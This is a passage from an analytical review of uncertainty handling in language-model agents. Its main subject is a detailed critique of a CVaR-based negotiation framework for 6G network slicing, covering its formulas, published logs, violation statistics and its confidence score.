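Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents. They sorted them by the type of uncertainty, how researchers estimate it and where in an agent's work it arises. They then ran agents on two benchmarks and asked them at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. The agents had up to six steps for each HotpotQA question, which requires facts from several documents, and up to 50 for each household task in ALFWorld.

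The researchers compared the agents' forecasts with the product of their confidence in each step, and with a baseline that used only the number of steps so far. The table shows how well each method separated successful runs from failed ones, where 0.5 is again chance.

| Model and task | Agent's forecast | Product of step confidences | Step count only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
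| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

In the household tasks, failing runs continue towards the 50-step limit, so the step count predicts failure well. It predicted failure better than both models' own forecasts, and Llama's forecasts were worse than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts, tested only on HotpotQA, ranked its runs better than the step count did but were too optimistic at every step. No method was best everywhere, so an operator would have to test a confidence signal on its own network before relying on it.

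In all four combinations of model and task, the agents were too confident late in a run. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts in the household task were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama's were 83 points too high by the end. An average over the whole run hides this late overconfidence because the early and late errors partly cancel. An agent usually hands over its work at the end, so a confidence score attached to a finished proposal may be at its least reliable when another agent reads it.

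An operator with records of past runs can rescale the forecasts to match how often the agent succeeded. This brought Llama's average calibration error close to zero, but only because the rescaled forecast was almost the same for every run, which made it useless for deciding which runs to stop.

The household runs also show how an early mistake can ruin a long task. The first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama, and both models' average confidence in that step was above 84%. In about 60% of these runs the agent later recovered the lost progress, yet only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents spent undoing the effects of the error.

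### Passing on the alternatives

A confidence score tells the next agent how doubtful a result is, but not what else might be true. An agent that receives "200 megabits per second, 55% confident" and then sees a high traffic reading can trust the 200 less, but it has no other figure to switch to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, instead pass on a list of possible answers, each with a weight and a compact record of the model's internal activity for that answer. The receiving program updates the weights when new evidence arrives:

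new weight of answer i ∝ ((1 − a) × bᵢ + a × pᵢ) × exp(rᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the weight that the program received, pᵢ is the weight that the new public evidence gives the answer, and the parameter a sets how much that evidence counts. The last term, rᵢ, is a learned correction for each answer. If a is 0 and the high reading gives r = 1 for 320 and r = 0 for 200, the weights move from 45% and 55% to 69% and 31%, so the program now plans for 320.

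Shi and colleagues tested LProp with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four sets of questions. One program formed candidate answers from private evidence, and a second saw only what the first passed on and the public evidence that came later. LProp separated right answers from wrong ones better than four other methods in all eight combinations of model and question set.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B: LProp | Qwen3-8B: best other method | Mistral-7B: LProp | Mistral-7B: best other method |
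|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no, several steps) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

LProp's answers scored 0.3 to 12 points higher than those of the best alternative. It also processed the fewest tokens in all eight settings. On average, it processed 61% fewer than a method in which agents describe their uncertainty in writing and reflect on it, and 71% fewer than one that samples alternative decisions. In tests with Qwen3-8B, LProp corrected more inherited errors than methods that passed on only the probabilities or a short written summary.

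The method needs access to a model's internal activity, which most commercial services don't provide, so it would not work with the large remote model in the negotiation experiment by Chergui and colleagues. It might work with the small local model in their tutorial. Changing the model may mean retraining parts of the system, which is awkward if different suppliers build the negotiating agents. The list of candidates is also fixed at the start. If the true traffic is 500 and the list contains only 200 and 320, the program can move weight to an "other" category, but that gives it no number to plan with.

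### Reading an opponent's hand

In a negotiation, some of an agent's uncertainty is about the other side. The crane agent may not know how much bandwidth the video service really needs and has to infer it from the offers it receives. Poker players similarly infer hidden cards from bets. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 estimates from Llama-3.1-70B during two-player poker. They compared these estimates with two sets of calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions.

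The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions. The model put the chance of a very weak hand at 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its estimates changed as play went on, but the changes were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). An agent like this might react to a small concession as strongly as to a large one, and misjudge how far the other side can go.

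This is a fault in how the model forms beliefs, so it is closer to overconfidence than to uncertainty neglect. The study covers only one model, from 2024. Poker players also have good reason to hide their cards, while two agents that work for the same operator could tell each other what they need.

### Has anyone shown a cascade in a network?

Researchers have begun to define and measure cascades in groups of language-model agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) says a false consensus occurs when agents' adoption of a false statement stays above a set level for several rounds in a row, which distinguishes lasting failures from passing ones. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) scores the false content in each agent's output and compares it with the previous agent's to detect whether errors grow or shrink along a chain. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent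 Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the pattern of communication between agents can amplify or suppress errors.

The claim that false certainty spreads and causes cascading failures in mobile networks seems to rest on analogy. The experiments on lost warnings, overconfidence and inherited errors used office tasks, software, quiz questions and a simulated household, so they can't show whether such cascades happen in a mobile network. Telecoms researchers may have tested this elsewhere.

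The analogy is strongest where agents pass on single figures, as the digital twin did in the tutorial's log, and weaker where the network can measure its own mistakes. If a split delays the crane's commands, the operator can detect that almost at once and reverse the split. But in the office tasks, nobody discovered that the document should have stayed inside the company. Network messages can also use fixed fields, and the summaries that kept their fixed fields lost far fewer warnings.

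A network could also suffer many failures at once without any message spreading them. Suppose fifty agents manage neighbouring cells and all consult a digital twin that engineers fitted before the stadium opened. On a match day, all fifty may accept splits that are too tight, even if each one passes on its doubts perfectly. This would look like a cascade from outside, but better hand-offs would not prevent it, because the fault is in the shared twin.

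## How would network agents bargain over tail risk?

Years before anyone used language models to manage networks, engineers were replacing averages with measures of tail risk. Bennis, Debbah and Poor (2018), in *Ultra-Reliable and Low-Latency Wireless Communication*, argued that designers of these networks can no longer rely on average delay or throughput. Alsenwi, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *eMBB-URLLC Resource Slicing*, applied CVaR to a base station that interrupts video transmissions to send urgent messages. When the station maximised the average data rate, it mostly interrupted users with weak signals. Adding CVaR to its goal shifted the interruptions to users with fast connections.

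Ordinary optimisation programs made those decisions. In the negotiation paper, Chergui, Bennis, Debbah and colleagues give a similar goal to language-model agents. Each agent simulates a split, looks at the slow cases and bargains for enough bandwidth and computing power to keep even those within its limit. Version 1 appeared in November 2025. Version 2 adds Christos Verikoukis as an author and changes the decision rule and the language model.

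### The network model

Each agent requests a pair of resources, a = (b, f), where b is bandwidth in megahertz and f is computing capacity in gigahertz. The delay limits are 50 milliseconds for eMBB and 10 for URLLC, and data queues first at the computer at the network's edge and then at the radio link. The anchoring paper by Chergui and colleagues uses the same kind of queues and updates them in short time steps of length τ:

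new edge queue = max(0, edge queue − f × R × τ) + newly arrived data

new radio queue = max(0, radio queue − b × s × τ) + data that the edge has just processed

Here R is the processing rate, 10 megabits per second per gigahertz in the negotiation paper, and s is the spectral efficiency, which varies between 5 and 7. A 23-megahertz share of bandwidth therefore carries 115 to 161 megabits per second, depending on the signal, while 19.5 gigahertz of computing capacity always processes 195 megabits per second.

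Little's law gives the average delay as the average amount of data waiting in the queues divided by the rate at which data arrives. If 0.9 megabits are waiting on average and 90 megabits arrive each second, the average delay is 10 milliseconds.

The digital twin draws many random values of s and returns a delay for each. *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (Carballo González, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) reuses the framework with 100 simulations per proposal. With so few runs, a CVaR at 0.99999 is the delay of the slowest run. The queue model also limits which delays the twin can produce. According to *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025), a model with steady flows, independent random efficiency and Little's law has no delay tail, so the paper uses bursty traffic and longer signal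 fades instead.

The network uses 5 watts whatever the split, plus 0.5 watts per megahertz and 0.2 watts per gigahertz. Using all 40 megahertz and 40 gigahertz takes 33 watts.

### The mean-based and tail-based rules

The mean-based policy compares the average simulated delay, μ, with the promised limit, L. It accepts a split if

μ ≤ L.

The tail-based policy replaces the average with CVaR and tightens the limit when the simulated delays vary a lot. In version 1, the agent first calculates a confidence score from the average delay and the standard deviation, σ:

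C = max(0, 1 − σ/μ)

It then multiplies the limit by this score and accepts a split if

CVaR ≤ C × L.

For the crane's hundred runs, C is 1 − 2.2/8.5, or about 0.74, so the limit tightens from 10 to 7.4 milliseconds. The CVaR at 0.99999 is 18, so the tail-based agent refuses the deal that the mean-based agent accepts.

Another check stops agents from holding more resources than they need. If an agent's CVaR is below a set fraction of the tightened limit, such as 60%, the agent counts as over-provisioned and has to make a concession. With a score of 0.94, the URLLC agent counts as satisfied only when its CVaR is between about 5.6 and 9.4 milliseconds.

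Chergui and colleagues treat C as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, meaning how far the agent should trust its twin. But the formula measures only how much the twin's runs differ from one another. A twin with outdated traffic data could still get a high score.

The scores in version 1's logs are all between 0.93 and 0.95, which is about what the random signal alone would produce. If radio delay is proportional to 1/s, the radio stage alone has a score of 0.90. One message in the logs lists a radio delay of 5.52 milliseconds and a computing delay of 3.26. If the computing delay doesn't vary, the two stages together have a score of 0.94, which matches the score in the message. In this case the score reflects the same radio randomness that CVaR already covers.

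### How version 2 changes the rule

Version 2 divides CVaR by C instead of multiplying the limit by C. This alone changes nothing, because CVaR/C ≤ L and CVaR ≤ C × L are the same condition. But version 2 also makes the adjustment only when C is below 0.9, and it aims for 80% of the promised limit. For the URLLC agent, this gives the following targets:

| Confidence score | Highest CVaR within target, version 1 | Highest CVaR within target, version 2 |
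|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.0 ms | 8.0 ms |
| 0.94 | 9.4 ms | 8.0 ms |
| 0.85 | 8.5 ms | 6.8 ms |
| 0.70 | 7.0 ms | 5.6 ms |

Version 2 is stricter at every score. Unlike the confidence score, its fixed margin also gives some protection when the twin's predictions are wrong. If the twin predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds and the true delay is 25% longer, the slice still meets its 10-millisecond limit. However, the highest acceptable CVaR drops abruptly from 8.0 milliseconds to 7.2 when the score falls just below the 0.90 cut-off.

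### One round of bargaining

The negotiation starts from a split that uses all the bandwidth and computing capacity, and it lasts at most five rounds. The language model handles one step in each round, and fixed code handles the others.

| Step | What happens | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The twin simulates both current requests and calculates CVaR and the confidence score | Fixed code |
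| Acceptance | If both agents are satisfied, the negotiation ends | Fixed code |
| Proposal | An agent that still has to bargain gets one or more candidate splits, with reasons | Language model |
| Selection | The twin tests the candidates, and the agent takes the one that uses least power within its limit | Fixed code |
| Correction | A search adds resources if the split is too slow, or removes them if it is over-provisioned | Fixed code |
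| Counter-proposal | The agent sends its corrected request to the other side | Fixed code, with the model's explanation |

According to the published algorithm, the prompt includes the other agent's request, what remains and the delay target the model has to meet. Version 1 uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, and version 2 uses otel-llm-1b-it, a telecoms model with a billion parameters that answers in under 1.5 seconds on a single graphics card.

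The logs show how the code ranks candidate splits. A split that meets the limit scores 100 minus its power use in watts, so one that uses 17.9 watts scores 82.1. A split that misses the limit scores −1,000 minus the number of milliseconds over the limit. These rules reproduce all nine scores in version 1's two published logs. In the paper's description, the score also penalises low confidence, but the logged scores include no separate confidence term.

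The correction step checks whether the radio or the edge computer causes more of the delay. If the split is too slow, the code adds bandwidth when the radio is the bottleneck and computing capacity when the edge computer is. If the split is much faster than necessary, the code cuts the resource that isn't the bottleneck and tests again. Both searches must stay within the resources the other agent has left available.

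If the agents don't agree within five rounds, the algorithm returns their latest requests anyway. This matters most when resources are scarce. If one slice needs 25 megahertz and the other needs 20, no split of 40 megahertz can satisfy both, and the algorithm has no rule for deciding which slice's requirement to leave unmet. An operator would have to add one, such as giving the crane priority over the video.

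### A negotiation from start to finish

The appendix to version 1 contains the log of a complete negotiation. Both agents use a CVaR at 0.99999.

| Stage | eMBB request | eMBB CVaR | URLLC request | URLLC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 21.93 MHz, 21.93 GHz | 16.9 ms | 18.07 MHz, 18.07 GHz | 11.2 ms |
| Candidate that the code selects | 14 MHz, 14 GHz | 26.4 ms | 23 MHz, 19.5 GHz | 9.3 ms |
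| Final agreement | 14 MHz, 4 GHz | 36.5 ms | 23 MHz, 19.5 GHz | 9.3 ms |

The starting split fails for both agents. The URLLC slice has a latency of 11.2 milliseconds, above its limit of 10, and the eMBB slice is so far below its own limit that it counts as over-provisioned.

The eMBB agent moves first. The language model suggests 20 megahertz with 20 gigahertz, 17.5 with 17.5, and 14 with 14. All three meet the 50-millisecond limit, so the code picks the last, which uses the least power at 12.3 watts. Its CVaR is 26.4 milliseconds, still under 60% of the limit, so the code looks for further savings. The computing stage causes only 8.8 milliseconds of the delay, and the code cuts its capacity by 2 gigahertz at a time:

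| Computing capacity | CVaR with 14 MHz |
|---|---|
| 14 GHz | 26.44 ms |
| 12 GHz | 27.31 ms |
| 10 GHz | 26.58 ms |
| 8 GHz | 26.80 ms |
| 6 GHz | 29.13 ms |
| 4 GHz | 36.53 ms |

The small drop between 12 and 10 gigahertz must come from the random draws, because less computing capacity can't make the slice faster. At 4 gigahertz, CVaR is above 30 milliseconds, so the slice no longer counts as over-provisioned and the search ends. This saves another 2 watts.

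The agent then sends its request with the model's explanation of the 14-gigahertz version, in which the proposal cuts resources "by over 35%". That is right for the bandwidth, but by then the code has cut the computing capacity by 82%. The code adds the final CVaR and power use in brackets at the end, so the message contains correct figures next to an explanation of a different split.

In its explanation, the model also cites the confidence score of 0.94 as a sign of a stable prediction and gives this as a reason to cut resources aggressively. A high score can therefore encourage a bold proposal even though it does not measure whether the twin matches the site.

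The URLLC agent now has 26 megahertz and 36 gigahertz to choose from. The model again suggests three splits.

| Candidate for URLLC | CVaR | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MHz, 20 GHz | 8.76 ms | 19.0 W | 81.00 |
| 23 MHz, 19.5 GHz | 9.31 ms | 17.9 W | 82.10 |
| 21 MHz, 18.5 GHz | 10.09 ms | 16.7 W | −1,000.09 |

The third candidate misses the limit by 0.09 milliseconds, so the code rejects it and picks the 23-megahertz split. A mean-based agent would probably have accepted the third candidate and saved 1.2 watts. The log doesn't include that candidate's average delay, but its confidence score of 0.95 suggests an average of about 9.2 milliseconds if only the radio signal varies, which is within the limit.

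In round 2, the twin checks both requests again and finds both agents satisfied. The code records the agreement without calling the language model. The two slices use 37 megahertz and 23.5 gigahertz and draw 28.2 watts, about 15% less than under the starting split.

Neither agent in this negotiation had to accept a split it would otherwise have refused, because the eMBB slice could give up nearly 8 megahertz and the URLLC slice needed only 5 more. In the log, the eMBB agent can choose from the full 40 megahertz and 40 gigahertz, although the published algorithm would have limited it to what the URLLC agent wasn't already requesting. In version 1's other, shorter log, the URLLC agent moves first and has priority. The order of moves would matter much more if the two slices together needed more than the network had.

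### The log does not follow the formula

Version 1's formula would multiply the 10-millisecond limit by the confidence score of 0.94, giving a target of 9.4 milliseconds. But in the log, the target is 10.00 milliseconds throughout and CVaR is unchanged. Apart from its 80% target, version 2 treats scores above 0.9 the same way, so the code behind the log may already have contained part of version 2's rule.

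The agreed URLLC split passes either way, since its CVaR of 9.31 milliseconds is just below 9.4 milliseconds. The eMBB agent's search would probably have ended one step earlier, at 6 gigahertz, because the formula also lowers the threshold for over-provisioning. In the shorter log, however, the URLLC agent chooses 16 megahertz and 13 gigahertz, with a CVaR of 9.82 milliseconds and a score of 0.94. That split would have failed under both version 1's formula and version 2's 8-millisecond target.

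### How much the language model decides

The language model supplied three of the four numbers in the final agreement, and the code found the fourth. But the model never decided how much risk was acceptable. The code calculated CVaR, set the target, rejected the split that was too slow and recorded the agreement. The framework puts the model inside a program that accounts for the tail, rather than teaching the model to do so. The program would work equally well with a model that neglected uncertainty completely, as long as the correction step could find a split within the limit.

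This division of labour is deliberate. The tutorial by Chergui and colleagues recommends separating "thinking" from "checking", so that a model generates several options and a digital twin validates them. But this may leave the model with little to do. With only two numbers per slice and a simple formula for power, a program could test all 1,600 combinations of whole megahertz and gigahertz and pick the one that uses the least power while meeting the limit. A language model would be more useful where the options are harder to list, or where an operator states the goal in ordinary words.

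Later work by the same group gives the model even less freedom. In the anchoring paper, the code can draw the opening request at random from a chosen distribution and instruct the model to propose it. The code also tells the agent whether to demand more, give way or save energy, and sets the size of the step. The paper on collective memory replaces the language model with a fixed policy in its evaluation, so that the model's own variation doesn't affect the comparison between memory systems.

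Agents in the negotiation paper also exchange their confidence scores, which is meant to stop them from acting on unreliable predictions. In the log, the URLLC agent's message gives its CVaR, its score and the bottleneck it was trying to fix, whereas agents in the tutorial's log passed on only single figures. But the algorithm calculates each agent's target from that agent's own score, and no rule adjusts the target for the other side's score. Exchanging scores can therefore only have an effect if the model reads the message and proposes something different.

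### Acceptable deals and fair ones

An agreement in this framework is any pair of requests that satisfies both agents, so it could be far from the best deal available. The memory paper by Chergui and colleagues compares agreements with a Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In its example, a radio agent wants to save energy and an edge agent wants to reduce delay. The split with the least bandwidth that keeps the delay promise uses 13.4 megahertz and 36.2 gigahertz, while the Nash solution uses 17.6 megahertz and 45 gigahertz. The radio agent gives up some energy savings to give the edge agent a larger safety margin.

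That paper also lets an agent declare that no agreement is possible, which the negotiation paper's algorithm does not. A controller that receives this declaration can keep the old split or call an engineer. If it receives only the latest requests after five rounds, it has to check whether they meet the limits.

The operator can also choose a different rule for each slice. In the design by Carballo González and colleagues, the URLLC agent uses CVaR at 0.99999 for messages between vehicles, while the eMBB agent deliberately uses average delay. Using the average works only while it stays well below the video's delay limit. Once the agents agree, the platform sends the network one request to prioritise the radio traffic and another to reserve the computing capacity.

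## What did the network experiment find, and what does it show?

Chergui and colleagues simulated negotiations between an eMBB agent and a URLLC agent under a mean-based policy and a tail-based policy, and counted violations of the delay SLA. In both versions of the negotiation paper, the tail-based policy produced no violations, while the mean-based policy produced some.

| | Version 1, mean-based | Version 1, tail-based | Version 2, mean-based | Version 2, tail-based |
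|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | otel-llm-1b-it | otel-llm-1b-it |
| Negotiations | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Violations | 5 URLLC, 1 eMBB | 0 | 11 URLLC | 0 |
| Energy saving | 27% (median) | 17% (median) | 26–30% | mostly 2–15% |

In version 1, the tail-based policy also lowered the 99.999th percentile of delay, the level that only one case in 100,000 should exceed. It fell from 10.6 to 9.5 milliseconds for URLLC and from 52.3 to 46.1 milliseconds for eMBB, about 11% each. Version 2 reports reductions of up to 51.7%.

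The difference in violations is probably real. If the two policies were equally reliable, chance would produce a result as lopsided as 11 to 0 in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Version 1's result of 5 to 0 is weaker evidence, since chance would produce one that lopsided about once in 20 experiments. Its 25% failure rate is also very uncertain, because with 20 negotiations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

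The misses in version 1 were small. Even at the 99.999th percentile, the mean-based URLLC slice was 0.6 milliseconds over its limit and the eMBB slice was 2.3 milliseconds over. The paper's title mentions "tail-event risk", but this simulation contains slightly late messages and no extreme delays. An operator might not care much about such small misses if, for example, its crane stops safely when a command is half a millisecond late.

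### What the reliability costs

Chergui and colleagues report that the tail-based policy saves less energy than the mean-based one. They call the larger saving a "false economy", but whether it is one depends on how much a violation costs.

Suppose the savings are relative to the 33 watts that the network draws at full use, as in the team's later anchoring study. In version 1, the tail-based policy then uses about 3.3 watts more and avoids six violations in 20 negotiations. The extra power is justified if avoiding one violation is worth at least 11 watts for as long as an agreement lasts. In version 2, using the midpoint of each range, the policy uses about 6.4 watts more and avoids 11 violations in 200 negotiations. This raises the break-even value to nearly 120 watts per avoided violation, about ten times the value in version 1.

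That may still be worthwhile for a crane. But with a saving of 2%, the two slices use almost the whole network and leave no room for a third. Some of the low savings could also come from negotiations that stalled near the starting split, which uses all the resources.

The small model in version 2 takes under 1.5 seconds per answer, so it needs at most 15 seconds in total, even if both agents need a new proposal in all five rounds. That is fast enough for the slow, non-real-time controller, where Chergui and colleagues intend to use it.

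### The baseline ignores the tail by rule

The paper describes uncertainty neglect as a "cognitive tendency" of agents that run on language models. To find such a tendency, a researcher has to let the model use the tail and see whether it does. The mean-based arm doesn't allow this. The paper says its agents "rely solely on the mean latency", because the rule for accepting a split compares the average delay with the limit. That rule leaves out the tail whichever language model the agents run on, and would do so even if they didn't use one.

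So the experiment measures how much such a rule hurts performance, but it can't measure how often a model would adopt the rule on its own. This is easy to miss because the paper calls the two arms "biased" and "unbiased", which makes the bias sound like a finding when it was part of the experiment's design.

Fixed code also corrects the model's proposals in both arms, so a cautious model and a reckless one could end up with similar agreements.

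The little evidence in the published logs about the model itself doesn't suggest neglect. In version 1's complete log, from the tail-based arm, Gemini describes the URLLC slice's CVaR of 11.22 milliseconds as a "risk" that "requires a substantial correction". Gemini uses the tail figure here, but this is a single negotiation and the prompt made that figure the target, so the log can't show what Gemini would do with a plain list of simulated delays.

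Version 2 would be a poor guide to language models in general even if its design had tested them. Featherless' *OTel-LLM-1B-IT* (2026), a hosting company's page on version 2's model, describes it as a version of Google's Gemma 3 1B tuned to answer telecoms questions from documents in the prompt, which is a different task from bargaining under risk. The violation rate was 5.5% with this tiny model and 25% with Gemini, which would be surprising if the model's own judgement determined the result. But the two versions also use different rules, and version 1's rate is too uncertain for a close comparison.

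The baseline is still a realistic warning for designers, since an agent in the tutorial by Chergui and colleagues also accepted a deal because of a single predicted delay. An engineer who writes "keep the predicted delay under 10 milliseconds" may unintentionally build a mean-based policy. The experiment shows that such a policy can break promises even when the twin describes the radio channel correctly.

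### CVaR and a wider margin at the same time

The two arms of version 2 differ in their target ranges as well as in how they measure delay. In the mean-based arm, the URLLC agent is satisfied only if its average delay is between 9.5 and 10 milliseconds. Below 9.5, it counts as over-provisioned and has to keep bargaining. In the tail-based arm, the agent is satisfied only if its CVaR is between 5.6 and 8 milliseconds.

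The mean-based agent is therefore pushed close to its limit, with at most 5% to spare, while the tail-based agent has to keep at least 20% in reserve. Using the tail instead of the mean could prevent violations, and so could the larger reserve, but the experiment changes both at once.

The simple model in which delay is proportional to 1/s roughly shows how much each one matters. In it, the longest delay is 1.19 times the average and practically equal to CVaR at 0.99999. The table applies the model to the two rules in version 2 and to two combinations that the experiment left out.

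| When the URLLC agent is satisfied | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 9.5–10 ms (version 2, mean-based) | 9.5–10.0 ms | 11.3–11.9 ms |
| CVaR of 9.5–10 ms | 8.0–8.4 ms | 9.5–10.0 ms |
| Average of 5.6–8 ms | 5.6–8.0 ms | 6.7–9.5 ms |
| CVaR of 5.6–8 ms (version 2, tail-based) | 4.7–6.7 ms | 5.6–8.0 ms |

Under this model, an agent that looked only at the average but used the tail-based arm's range would never exceed 10 milliseconds. So either the wider margin or CVaR alone could have removed every violation, though CVaR alone would only just have done so.

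The average delay falls by about 4 milliseconds from the first row to the last, measured between the midpoints of their ranges. Switching from the average to CVaR accounts for about 1.5 milliseconds of that, and the wider margin accounts for the other 2.5. Much of the extra energy used in version 2 may therefore come from the margin, in which case version 2's low savings exaggerate how much energy CVaR itself adds.

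CVaR has a clearer advantage when delays have a long tail. If delays are exponentially distributed, a 20% margin on the average is far too small. A policy that measures the tail can detect this problem, provided that the twin simulates the tail. A test of this advantage would include traffic with an unsafe tail but an average delay that looks safe.

The experiment had only two arms, so it can't separate the contributions of CVaR, the margin, the model and the confidence score. Four more comparisons would separate them.

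| Missing comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| A mean-based policy with the tail-based arm's margin | How much of the benefit comes from CVaR |
| Random proposals in place of the language model's | How much the model contributes |
| A model that sees every simulated delay, with no rule, correction or instruction about risk | Whether the model neglects the tail by itself |
| A digital twin that engineers fitted to the wrong traffic | Whether the confidence score detects a bad twin |

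Only the third comparison would test for uncertainty neglect as the paper defines it. It would also take little extra work, since the twin already produces the delays.

### How much 200 clean negotiations can prove

The true violation rate could be above zero even though no violations occurred in 200 negotiations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends the "rule of three" for drugs with no recorded side effects. Under this rule, if an event never occurs in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 negotiations. The rule is too rough for version 1's 20 negotiations, where an exact calculation gives 14%.

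A reliability of 99.999% allows one violation in 100,000 trials, and a violation rate of 1.5% would be 1,500 times that. By the same rule, researchers would need 300,000 consecutive trials without a violation to support 99.999% reliability.

What counts as a trial also matters. *Statistical Tools and Methodologies for Ultrareliable Low-Latency Communication* (López, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) notes that engineers often define reliability as the probability that one unit of data arrives within a certain time. A negotiation is a much larger unit, because the split it produces may carry millions of messages. Recording each message's delay would provide far more data per negotiation. But messages sent under the same split and traffic tend to be late together, so a million messages from one negotiation provide much less information than a million from separate negotiations.

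Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 by direct simulation takes about 10 million independent runs for a relative standard error of 10%, and about a billion for 1%. Extreme value theory can reduce the number of runs by fitting a curve to the largest observed values and extending it to rarer ones. In *Wireless Channel Modeling Based on Extreme Value Theory for Ultra-Reliable Communications* (2020), 200,000 samples were enough to model the tail of a radio channel, whereas the usual approach to one-in-a-million events would take a million or more. The negotiation paper's abstract describes CVaR as part of extreme value theory, but CVaR is only an average over the tail and doesn't by itself extend the tail beyond the cases that the twin has simulated.

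### Percentiles that don't fit the violations

The small sample also affects the reported percentiles. According to version 1, about 5% of the mean-based eMBB delays exceed 50 milliseconds, and the policy had one violation in 20 negotiations, which is also 5%. This suggests that each negotiation contributed one delay to the results. With 20 values, the "99.999th percentile" is practically the largest value, so the reduction from 10.6 to 9.5 milliseconds may reflect just one negotiation from each arm.

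Version 2 has a more serious problem. It gives the mean-based URLLC slice a 99.999th-percentile delay of 7.4 milliseconds, which would mean that at most one delay in 100,000 is longer. But the slice exceeded 10 milliseconds in 11 of 200 negotiations. If both figures came from the same data, every percentile above about the 94.5th would be over 10 milliseconds.

The 7.4-millisecond percentile is also hard to reconcile with the rule that produced it. The mean-based agent is satisfied only when the average predicted delay is at least 9.5 milliseconds, and the rare, long delays can't be shorter than the average. The percentile may come from a different set of delays, such as those under lighter traffic, or many negotiations may have ended without satisfying both agents.

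The violation count may not refer to individual messages either. If an agent keeps its average delay between 9.5 and 10 milliseconds and only the radio signal varies, roughly a quarter to a half of its messages should take longer than 10. One message from each of 200 negotiations would give about 50 to 95 violations, far more than 11. The count would make more sense if a violation meant that the average delay over a whole trial was too long. Keeping that average within the limit would be a much weaker promise than on-time delivery in 99.999% of cases.

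None of this changes the direction of the result, because the tail-based policy aims for shorter delays and should have fewer violations under any of these definitions. But readers can't interpret the reported reduction of up to 51.7% without knowing which delays the percentiles describe.

### The confidence score measures spread

The tail-based policy also uses a confidence score, C = 1 − σ/μ, which is meant to protect against errors in the digital twin. But the standard deviation σ and the average μ both come from the twin, so the score doesn't compare the twin with the real network.

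*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that researchers usually associate this kind of spread with aleatoric uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), this uncertainty would remain even if someone knew a model's parameters perfectly, so even a flawless twin would score below 1.

The delay model from the previous comparison shows how little errors in the twin affect the score. The standard deviation of 1/s is 0.0164 and its average is 0.1682, so C is 0.903. More bandwidth shortens all the delays by the same proportion, so the ratio of the standard deviation to the average stays the same. The ratio also stays the same if a mistake makes every predicted delay too short by the same factor.

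| Digital twin | Confidence score |
|---|---|
| Correct, with delay proportional to 1/s | 0.90 |
| Wrong, with every predicted delay half the true one | 0.90 |
| Wrong, because it ignores changes in the signal | 1.00 |
| Correct, with exponential delays | 0 |

The twin that leaves out the radio channel's randomness gets a perfect score, while a correct twin of a simple queue gets the lowest possible score. In the exponential case, version 1's formula would reduce the delay limit to zero and version 2's would divide by zero, so neither version could accept any split, however short its average delay.

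The score, C, may have had no effect in the experiment, because version 2 adjusts CVaR only when C is below 0.9. If only the radio signal varies, C should stay above 0.9, as it did in version 1's logs. With few simulated runs, a delay that came only from the radio could occasionally score below 0.9 by chance, but the edge computer contributed a substantial part of the delay in the logs. If the score had no effect, the tail-based arm's protection in version 2 came entirely from CVaR and the fixed 20% margin.

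Queues could change this, because when traffic nearly fills a link, a short drop in the signal leaves a backlog that also delays later messages. The delays then vary much more than the signal does, and C could fall well below 0.9. The policy would sensibly become more cautious, but in response to randomness that CVaR already covers.

In version 1's formula, a score that always stays near 0.94 works as a fixed margin of about 6%. A measure of epistemic uncertainty is supposed to widen the margin when the twin is badly wrong, and this score doesn't.

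In their own tutorial, Chergui and colleagues recommend better ways to measure uncertainty: Bayesian methods or ensembles, which are groups of models that make separate predictions. Suppose one twin uses last year's traffic and predicts an average delay of 8 milliseconds, while another includes the new stadium and predicts 14. Both could have a confidence score of 0.90, but the 6-millisecond gap between their predictions would show that the operator doesn't know which conditions to plan for.

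### Code and replications

According to the listing for version 1, the code is available for non-commercial use. Other researchers should therefore be able to settle several of these points, such as what counts as a violation in version 2 and which delays its percentiles include. The small model in version 2 has open weights, so they could repeat the 200 negotiations on a single graphics card, without a paid service.

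No independent group seems to have published a replication or a detailed reply. The anchoring study by Chergui and colleagues is not a replication, because it uses CVaR to assess delay in both arms, with no mean-based policy for comparison.

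## Which other remedies work, and how well?

The tail-based policy of Chergui and colleagues calculates risk in fixed code around the language model. Designers can also put that calculation in the prompt, in a tool the model consults, in a planner that looks several steps ahead, in a feedback loop that adjusts the agent after each outcome, or in the model's training. Some of these methods have mathematical guarantees, but they depend on conditions that a mobile network may not meet.

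### Separate prompts for separate questions

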